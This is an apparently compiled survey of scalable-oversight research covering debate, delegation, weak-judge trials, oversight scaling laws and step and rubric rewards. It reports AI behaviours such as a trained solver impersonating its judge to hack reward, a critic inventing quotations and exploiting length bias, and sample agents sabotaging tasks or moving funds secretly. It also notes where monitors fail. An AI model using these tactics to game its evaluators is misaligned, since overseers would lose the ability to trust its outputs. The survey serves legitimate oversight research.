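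These lists were a form of decomposition. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and the list included looking up exactly what each meant. Whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one item on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

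The group with the lists was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, after doing their research. Confirmation bias would produce this result, but so would websites that mislead people and models in the same way.

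Such disappointing results are common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both only when people alone were better than the AI alone.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* describes a more successful attempt at Google DeepMind. The researchers first found cases where people were better than the AI, then limited what the AI showed them.

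The task was to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the checker's verdict on all others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

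The researchers then gave different groups of raters nine forms of help with the uncertain sentences. Only one form, search results with selected quotations, was significantly better than no help. It raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy did not change significantly (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it).

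Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. Raters who saw two analyses arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate, did about as well as those with no help, whether the checker's verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the analyses, which were twice as long as the next longest form of help.

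When several raters judged each uncertain sentence with the help of quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. That figure is probably optimistic, because some raters had practised in earlier rounds and the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. In a later round, the raters' unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the full analysis with its verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences.

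### Delegating parts of a question

The raters in that study still judged whole sentences. In *subtask delegation*, a model splits a question, answers the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. This resembles the division of labour in amplification, except that here the model does the splitting.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested decomposition with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model divided each question into parts, answered each part and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. Participants had to answer any part where the model's confidence was below 0.8, and could correct its answers to the others. The model then combined the answers into a final answer.

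The questions came from existing tests of factual knowledge, reading, reasoning and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The model split each question into 8.86 parts on average and sent 20% of the parts to people. None of the participants were experts.

Xu and colleagues tried delegation only on questions where the model's confidence was low, generally the lowest 10% in each test. That left 122 questions for measuring results. The table compares delegation with the majority answer of people without help and with the model alone. It combines three tests of deception into one row.

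| Task | Questions | Parts sent to people | People alone | Delegation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to find on the web | 20 | 48.6% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| Long stories | 16 | 0.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Specialist academic questions | 11 | 32.6% | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 23.0% | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 21.2% | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
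| Deceptive AI behaviour | 17 | 5.4% | 52.9% | 0% | 82.4% |
| All | 122 | 20.0% | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

Delegation did worse overall than people alone, with 36 correct answers compared with 43. The results differ widely between rows, but each row contains few questions. The rise of 25 percentage points on long stories, for example, comes from four more correct answers out of 16.

Human judgement also contributed little to those four answers. The model sent people only 0.5% of the parts of these questions, and delegation scored exactly the same as the model alone. The result compares a model that can read a long story quickly with people who struggle to, and isn't evidence that splitting the question helped anyone judge it.

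The web questions are better evidence for delegation, because people answered nearly half of the parts and the combined answers beat those of people alone and the model alone. Answering these questions requires connecting several facts, for example to find a politician who joined one body in the year of some event and another body in the year of a different event. People can look up each fact separately, and the model can then combine them. But the gain over people alone was only two questions out of 20.

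On GPQA, correct answers fell from six out of 12 to one, a drop of 41.7 percentage points. Many of these questions require working out a molecule's structure from several clues at once, so the answer to one part may depend on all the others. On some questions, the model answered every part with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sent nothing to people, yet its final answer was wrong. The true drop may also be smaller, because the correct option always came first in this test. People chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, so some of their unaided correct answers may have been due to its position.

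### How the split lost the question

Xu and colleagues' detailed results show that accuracy on deception fell to zero with delegation, although their introduction gives the change as zero points. People alone had been right on nine of the 17 conversations, and the model alone on 14.

In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The evaluator had to judge whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten parts about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another conversation, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini split this one into 14 parts about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all with high confidence and sent none to a person.

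All those answers could have been correct without revealing whether the AI system had done anything wrong, and no later step added that question back. Participants could see the original question, but the form asked them only about the parts. Guessing should have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero out of 17 suggests that the final answers often did not mention suspicious behaviour at all.

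Sending people only the uncertain parts made the failure harder to catch. The model was confident about the gardening, perhaps rightly, so the method didn't send those parts to people. For deception, Xu and colleagues also tried 39 ways of measuring the model's confidence in its whole answers, and none distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

A similar omission spoiled the model's work on some of the reasoning puzzles. In puzzles about who is lying, the model translated each person's statement into formal logic with complete confidence, but left out the step of working out which statements could be true together. As with the car mechanics' fault trees, the listed items were sensible, and nothing in the list showed that the most important one was missing.

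It is also unclear how independent the participants' answers were. Xu and colleagues describe an interface that showed the model's answer and confidence beside every part. Elsewhere they write that participants did not see the model's answers, and suggest that this is why delegation caused less over-reliance than another form of help. The description of the interface is more specific, so participants probably did see the answers. If so, that explanation would be wrong.

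In the other form of help, people saw the model's two most likely answers. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the improvement was clear only on questions the model had got right. When the model was wrong, people adopted its suggestion in 61% of responses.

### Keeping the question in view

Shi and colleagues redesigned delegation to prevent this failure. Their model, Gemini 3 Flash, states the overall objective and then explains how each part relates to it. It answers each part several times and measures its confidence by how much the answers agree. The rater can edit the answers the model is confident about and must supply the others. If something remains unresolved, the model can split it again. Finally, the rater reviews the combined answer instead of leaving the verdict to the model.

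Raters' accuracy at detecting deception did not fall sharply this time, as it had in the earlier study. On 106 records of AI agents that might have been sabotaging their task, individual raters were right 56.0% of the time without help and 68.6% with delegation. On a separate test of lies by AI systems, the figures were 45.8% and 47.9%. Shi and colleagues used a different model and different raters from the earlier study, so we can't conclude from these results that explaining each part's purpose made the difference. Some reference answers are also doubtful, because the answer for at least one record seems to count sabotage only if it succeeded.

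Across all 3,957 items, the accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with delegation. But on the items that Gemini got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

### How a higher average can hide weaker oversight

Two measures explain how both changes can happen at once. *Opportunity*, written $\Omega$, is the share of items on which people are right and the model is wrong. *Risk*, written $R$, is the share on which people are wrong and the model is right:

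$$\Omega = P(\text{people right, model wrong}), \qquad R = P(\text{people wrong, model right})$$

If someone could always tell which of the two sources to believe, the combined accuracy would be the model's accuracy plus $\Omega$. The gain over the better source would be the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$.

The percentages that Shi and colleagues report imply the following results for every 1,000 items:

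| | People without help | People with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Both people and Gemini right | 492 | 565 |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 132 | 80 |
| Only Gemini right (risk) | 142 | 69 |
| Both wrong | 234 | 286 |
| People right in total | 624 | 645 |

Gemini alone is right on 634 of the 1,000 items. Without help, people are right on 132 of the items it gets wrong, so someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would be right on 766. With delegation, people make about 73 fewer mistakes on items that Gemini gets right, but they also correct about 52 fewer of its errors. Their own score rises by about 20, but the best possible combined score falls to 714.

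Delegation has made people's answers slightly more accurate, but it has made people much less useful for catching the model's mistakes, because they now repeat more of them. Average accuracy alone would show only the small improvement. Losing this check matters more because people had been relatively independent of the models. Without help, their errors overlapped less with each model's errors than the errors of Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet overlapped with each other.

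These comparisons are observational, because the researchers collected the judgements with and without help in separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning people to them. On a test of household robots' plans, for example, 11 people rated without help and 43 with delegation. Some of the difference may therefore reflect who took part. But a second form of help produced a similar pattern. When Claude Sonnet offered raters three possible answers, committees' overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%), but their accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

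For the robot plans, raters had to decide whether a robot should carry out a task or refuse it. Delegation made committees more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans, which is a safety concern. Their accuracy on safe plans improved, but on detailed unsafe plans it fell from 89.7% without help to 84.9% with delegation.

One likely reason is that delegation left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts in advance, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no part blank. Raters mostly reviewed a finished analysis, much like the raters at Google DeepMind who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict.

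Splitting a judgement into narrower questions can steer people even when it looks like careful deliberation. In one case, raters chose between two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. Three raters without help all chose reply A, as did the user. With delegation, the raters saw a series of narrower questions that Gemini had already answered. Gemini had picked B as the more empathetic reply, with 100% confidence, and also as the better reply overall. All three raters chose B. Gemini's answers corrected no factual mistakes and mainly repeated its preference for B.

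Delegation could also lead people away from a correct answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a certain Danish producer. Gemini reached the right answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, but the interface showed raters only the parts, not that answer. Three raters each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Shi and colleagues chose both cases from those where help had the largest effect, so the cases illustrate what can go wrong but don't show how often it does.

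In principle, a developer could capture the remaining gain by working out when to trust the person over the model. Shi and colleagues tried this with 260 combinations of tests, confidence measures and forms of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules scored on average 0.3 points lower than using the better source alone. Raters with delegation also reported more confidence, so a rule that favours the more confident source chose their judgements more often, even though they corrected fewer errors.

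Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's, or giving them evidence without a verdict. They recommend testing both methods on wrong answers that the model is confident about, because a system that refers only cases the model is unsure about would never show people those answers.

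## Experiments in which a weaker model replaces the human evaluator

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers test debate with an AI model as the judge. They choose a judge weaker than the models it judges, because people may be weaker than future AI systems. They then compare its verdicts with known answers. In the screening example, a small model with little medical knowledge would judge reviews written by a much larger one.

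Replacing the human evaluator with a weaker model lets researchers run far more trials. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Researchers can also widen or narrow the gap in ability between the judge and the models it evaluates by changing only the judge.

### Choosing a fair comparison

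A judge who does well after a debate may have known the answer already, so researchers also ask the judge to answer without a debate. They usually also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe consultancy as simulating a worst case of training on human ratings, in which evaluators can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

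Consultancy is easy to beat. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant has an accuracy of exactly 50%. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, because even if it believes every honest consultant, it must also believe 80% of the dishonest ones.

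In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. This is closer to ordinary use, because a user typically reviews a single model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. But a judge can score well by always agreeing with the adviser. In the trials by Kenton and colleagues, the adviser picked the right answer to 84% of the questions that came without a source text, so such a judge would have scored 84% on them. The judge's accuracy when the adviser is wrong is therefore more informative than its average accuracy. *Open debate* adds an opponent that must argue for the answer the adviser rejected.

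### Debate trials in 2026

Carro and colleagues showed the same set of debates to people and to models. The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true claim and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
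|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who talked to a single consultant did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The human gain is less impressive than it looks because about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, and people who start at 41.3% and then guess at random will rise to 50% on average.

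The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which made them poor substitutes for people who could not. Debate had few wrong answers to correct and could lead these models to abandon correct ones. Gemma, a very small model, could answer fewer questions on its own, but its accuracy ended up near chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps. The judges saw a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle with a stronger model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic first said whether it agreed with the solution. The paper compared debate with open consultancy, so nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong.

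The researchers tested five pairs of models, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims by working through the problem. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Among the correct verdicts that reviewers examined, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 82% of those from consultancies but only 31% of those from debates, so having a critic seems to have made it less careful. A better critic and a judge that checked its claims always occurred together, so it is unclear from five pairs whether one matters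 more than the other.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs. Weak judges may also find arguments hard to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% for the two stronger judges.

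None of these trials trained the debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of cases. The judge's approval rose while the solver's accuracy fell.

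The researchers then added a critic that earned whatever reward the solver lost. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers. But this worked only because they limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage, so rebuttals may matter more in training than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

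### The pattern across nine tasks

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues remains useful because it covers nine varied tasks, including reading, mathematics, logic, science and images, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the arguments for each side, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. Its advantage over the judge answering alone depended mainly on whether the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When they could, debate helped every judge except Gemma, but all the judges did better when they read the text themselves. Without a hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

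Gemma's result fits Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate harms judges below some level of ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro's result does not, but that model was as capable as the debaters and could answer the questions without them. Debate seems to need a judge that can follow the arguments and still gain information from them.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the adviser's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. Kenton and colleagues caution that developers had trained all the debaters to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win and found that model judges became more accurate. Training consultants to persuade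 did not improve judges' accuracy.

### How success changes with the gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well oversight would work as the capability gap between the overseer and the AI it oversees widened. They had models play four games between an overseer and an adversary. In the debate game, the overseer was the judge. In the others, it had to find a hidden killer among the players (Mafia), detect a flaw planted in a program (Backdoor Code), or stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company (Wargames).

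Each model received two ratings per game, $E_G$ as overseer and $E_H$ as adversary, fitted to the results so that

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

This is the Elo formula from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. An overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. The researchers plotted these ratings against general ability, measured by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected a sloping line with flat ends, because a model below some level cannot play at all and one above some level cannot get any better. Where the data showed no flat ends, they fitted a straight line.

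In debate, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the adversary more than the overseer, mainly because more capable adversaries more often planted a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an adversary of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating. If the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, the chances of success are:

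| Steps | Increase in ability per step | Overseer wins each step | Overseer wins every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

A smaller step is less likely to fail, but each extra step adds another chance of failure. Engels and colleagues estimate that, for a gap of 400 points and with the best number of steps, the success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's higher rate is misleading, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

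The strongest and weakest models they tested were only 274 points apart, so the estimates for a 400-point gap also assume that the lines continue beyond the data. Multiplying the probabilities also requires the outcomes to be independent, and they aren't if every model in the chain overlooks the same trick.

### Answering sub-questions separately

Models can also replace the helpers who each answer part of a question. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this with an early Anthropic model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One question, for instance, was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model split this into when each band formed (1996 and 2004) and compared the dates.

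In one version, the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single passage. In another, called *factored decomposition*, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question. The researchers measured accuracy and *faithfulness*, meaning how well the stated reasoning reflects the way the model reached its answer. If the reasoning is unfaithful, an evaluator may be checking steps that had no effect on the answer.

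| | Direct answer | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one passage | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when researchers put a mistake in the reasoning | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Both forms of splitting made the final answer depend more on the stated reasoning. But only separate contexts protected the model from the user's suggestion, probably because the suggestion was absent when it answered the sub-questions. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend separating human assessors for a similar reason. Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points compared with ordinary reasoning. Some sub-questions also made no sense without the original question, a problem that Ought's relay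 teams had too.

These results come from one model and four sets of fairly simple questions. More recently, *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) reported that nine models, ranging from a tiny model to one of the most capable, scored identically on tasks the researchers had split up. On the one task that could not be split, stronger models did better. The method first identifies everything that follows fixed rules and handles it without the model, so the equal scores may mean little was left for the model to judge.

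### How model judges differ from people

Swapping one model judge for another can show what happens when a judge lacks knowledge or skill, but it reveals much less about errors that come from people's beliefs and loyalties.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judges on claims about COVID-19. The 68 human judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. After debates between two copies of GPT-4o, the human judges were right 70.1% of the time and a GPT-4o judge 69.8%, but the model agreed with the human verdict only 67.9% of the time. This implies that each was right on about half of the claims the other got wrong.

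The researchers then told the model to judge as a particular participant would, and described that person's age, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other characteristics. After debates, the model's agreement with the participants did not improve (66.1%), but its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%, higher than that of the participants it was imitating. In consultancies, the descriptions raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

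Carro and colleagues also told models to hold false beliefs. With such instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. This difference suggests that these tests reveal more about each model than about mistaken people.

A model judge may also make the same mistakes as the system it judges. If both debaters and the judge accept the same falsehood, none of them will challenge it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that model judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap especially strongly between models from the same developer. Switching to a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*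 (2026) found that language models and two specialised judging models tended to make errors in the same places. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that checking for contradictions does not catch an error that models share consistently.

The same overlap affects panels of judges. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion without a required consensus raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answer more often when they were right (16.5%) than when they were wrong (8.6%). The mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, with minority judges changing their answer 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong.

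## Training models on human judgements of parts

Most of the experiments so far used judgements to score answers. When developers train a model on judgements instead, the model also learns any mistakes in them. Developers have made the evaluator's task smaller by having her judge one piece of the material, one step of the reasoning, or one requirement at a time.

### Summaries of summaries

An evaluator would normally have to read a novel to judge a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that this took more than 12 hours per book. They wanted to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books averaging more than 100,000 words, but it could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

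A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in order, 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarised each group as if it were a new passage. After two more rounds, a single summary usually covered the whole book. The model also received summaries of the preceding text with each piece, so it could follow the story.

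Evaluators worked on one piece at a time. They wrote some summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of summaries that the model had written, and their choices were used to train a reward model. Reading a passage took about two and a half minutes, and each comparison took another minute and a half. Evaluators judged every summary only against the text that the model had received. At the higher levels, that text consisted of other summaries, which might already be wrong.

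The researchers tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. On average, though, they were much worse than summaries by people and scored well below the model's work at any single level.

Some errors arose because the model lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal. An evaluator at the next level would see only that report. She should approve a summary that repeats it, because the summary matches its source, even though it is wrong about the book.

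Other faults arose without a mistake in any one piece. A novel may show growing resentment through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme disappears as the summaries get shorter. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Training on the higher levels did not fix this. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on all levels. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why, but they noticed that evaluators agreed less often when working from incoherent summaries. Poor lower-level summaries may therefore have made feedback at the higher levels less reliable.

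Evaluators might have caught more errors if they could have checked the book whenever a summary looked confused. The researchers liked this idea but did not try it, partly because GPT-3 could not read enough text at once to learn from such judgements. Current models can process a whole book at once, but a person still needs 12 hours to read one.

### Labels on each step

An evaluator can easily read a short mathematical solution in full. A program can check the final answer, but a right answer may rest on bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. Asked how many masks he uses in two days, a model correctly answered 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

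The researchers compared *outcome-based* feedback, which concerns only the final answer, with *process-based* feedback, which concerns each step. To label the steps, evaluators saw a school-level word problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

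Each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and the researchers selected one either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model. The last column shows how often a right answer came with at least one faulty step.

| How the model learned | How researchers selected a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
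| Imitating people's solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Feedback on final answers alone was almost enough to get the answers right, and it took far less human effort, but it was much less effective at getting the reasoning right. The last two rows barely differ, though, so step labels added little once the model had learned from people's solutions.

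This may be because the reward model trained on final answers had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. A bad step in mathematics rarely leads to a right answer, but a system that manipulates its users may well raise their reported satisfaction.

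Evaluators also disagreed about the steps, even in school arithmetic. The 11.4% in the second row is an average. The figure would be 4.8% if both evaluators had to find a fault, and 18.0% if one was enough.

Step labels made a clearer difference on harder problems. In 2023, OpenAI researchers released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a demanding test. Training on steps significantly outperformed training on final answers, and a model trained with the step labels solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. OpenAI used harder problems and about 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues, and either difference could explain the larger benefit.

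### What replaced human step labels

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so developers soon automated it. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes two early systems, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that estimate a step's value by having a model complete the solution many times from that point and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.8.

These scores depend entirely on outcomes, although they look like process-based feedback. They measure whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is sound. The claim that there are two days in a day could score well, because a model that wrote it would probably still arrive at 12.

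Later verifiers explain what is wrong with a step before they score it. Developers have also applied step-level checking outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* checks whether each step of an answer based on web searches is logically sound and supported by the retrieved text, and *BioPRM* (2026) checks biological protocols. Formal verification tools can replace people in labelling the steps that the tools can check, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes.

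*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that learned verifiers typically failed on problems harder than those in the two standard collections, and did worse than general models asked to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on these verifiers' scores can exploit quirks in the scoring without reasoning any better.

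One response is to make the checker stricter. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI system splits a proof into minimal steps and marks each as verified, open or flawed. A step remains open unless the system can justify every fact used in that step. The system may not replace a weak argument with a better one, and it may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific flaw.

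Even a perfect check covers only the written steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network, so unfaithful reasoning remains a problem.

### Separate rules

A conversation has no final answer to check and often no clear steps, so developers may instead split the standard for a good reply into separate rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Evaluators received one rule at a time, tried to make the chatbot break it, and judged whether they had succeeded. One reward model learned to predict these judgements, and others learned to predict which replies evaluators preferred overall. Training used both kinds of score. People who tried to make the trained chatbot break a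 rule succeeded 8% of the time.

The study also compared narrow questions with a broad one on the same conversations. Evaluators judged whether the chatbot had broken each specific rule about harm, and whether it had said anything harmful at all. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on the general question. The general question also covers harms that no rule mentions, and these may be harder to agree about. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that the judgements are more accurate.

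The specific rules also drew attention to problems that people otherwise overlooked. Evaluators looking for any kind of harm seldom tested for financial advice, although their instructions listed it. But in at least 19 of 566 conversations, these evaluators found a harm that no specific rule covered.

Some faults show up only across many conversations. Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the chatbot follow its rules better but increased its bias on some tests of stereotyping.

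### How a rubric becomes a reward

Sparrow's rules applied to every conversation, whereas a *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one particular question. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, has rubrics for 5,000 conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. The physicians decide what a good response should contain, and an AI grader checks whether each response contains it.

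Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics to train models as well as test them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the rubric, guided by a reference answer, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. Rubrics can supply a reward when no program can check the answer. Even when a program can, rubrics can penalise bad reasoning behind a correct result, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains.

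*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simple scoring formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the grader considers the criterion satisfied and 0 otherwise. Suppose a developer applies this formula to two reviews of the cancer screening test, which in fact prevents 3 deaths per 1,000 people screened.

| Criterion | Weight | Review A | Review B |
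|---|---|---|---|
| States how many deaths screening prevents | 5 | Yes (3 per 1,000) | Yes (30 per 1,000) |
| States how many false alarms it causes | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how the authors found the studies | 3 | No | Yes |
| Discusses weaknesses in the evidence | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a summary for non-specialists | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 11/15 = 0.73 | 15/15 = 1.00 |

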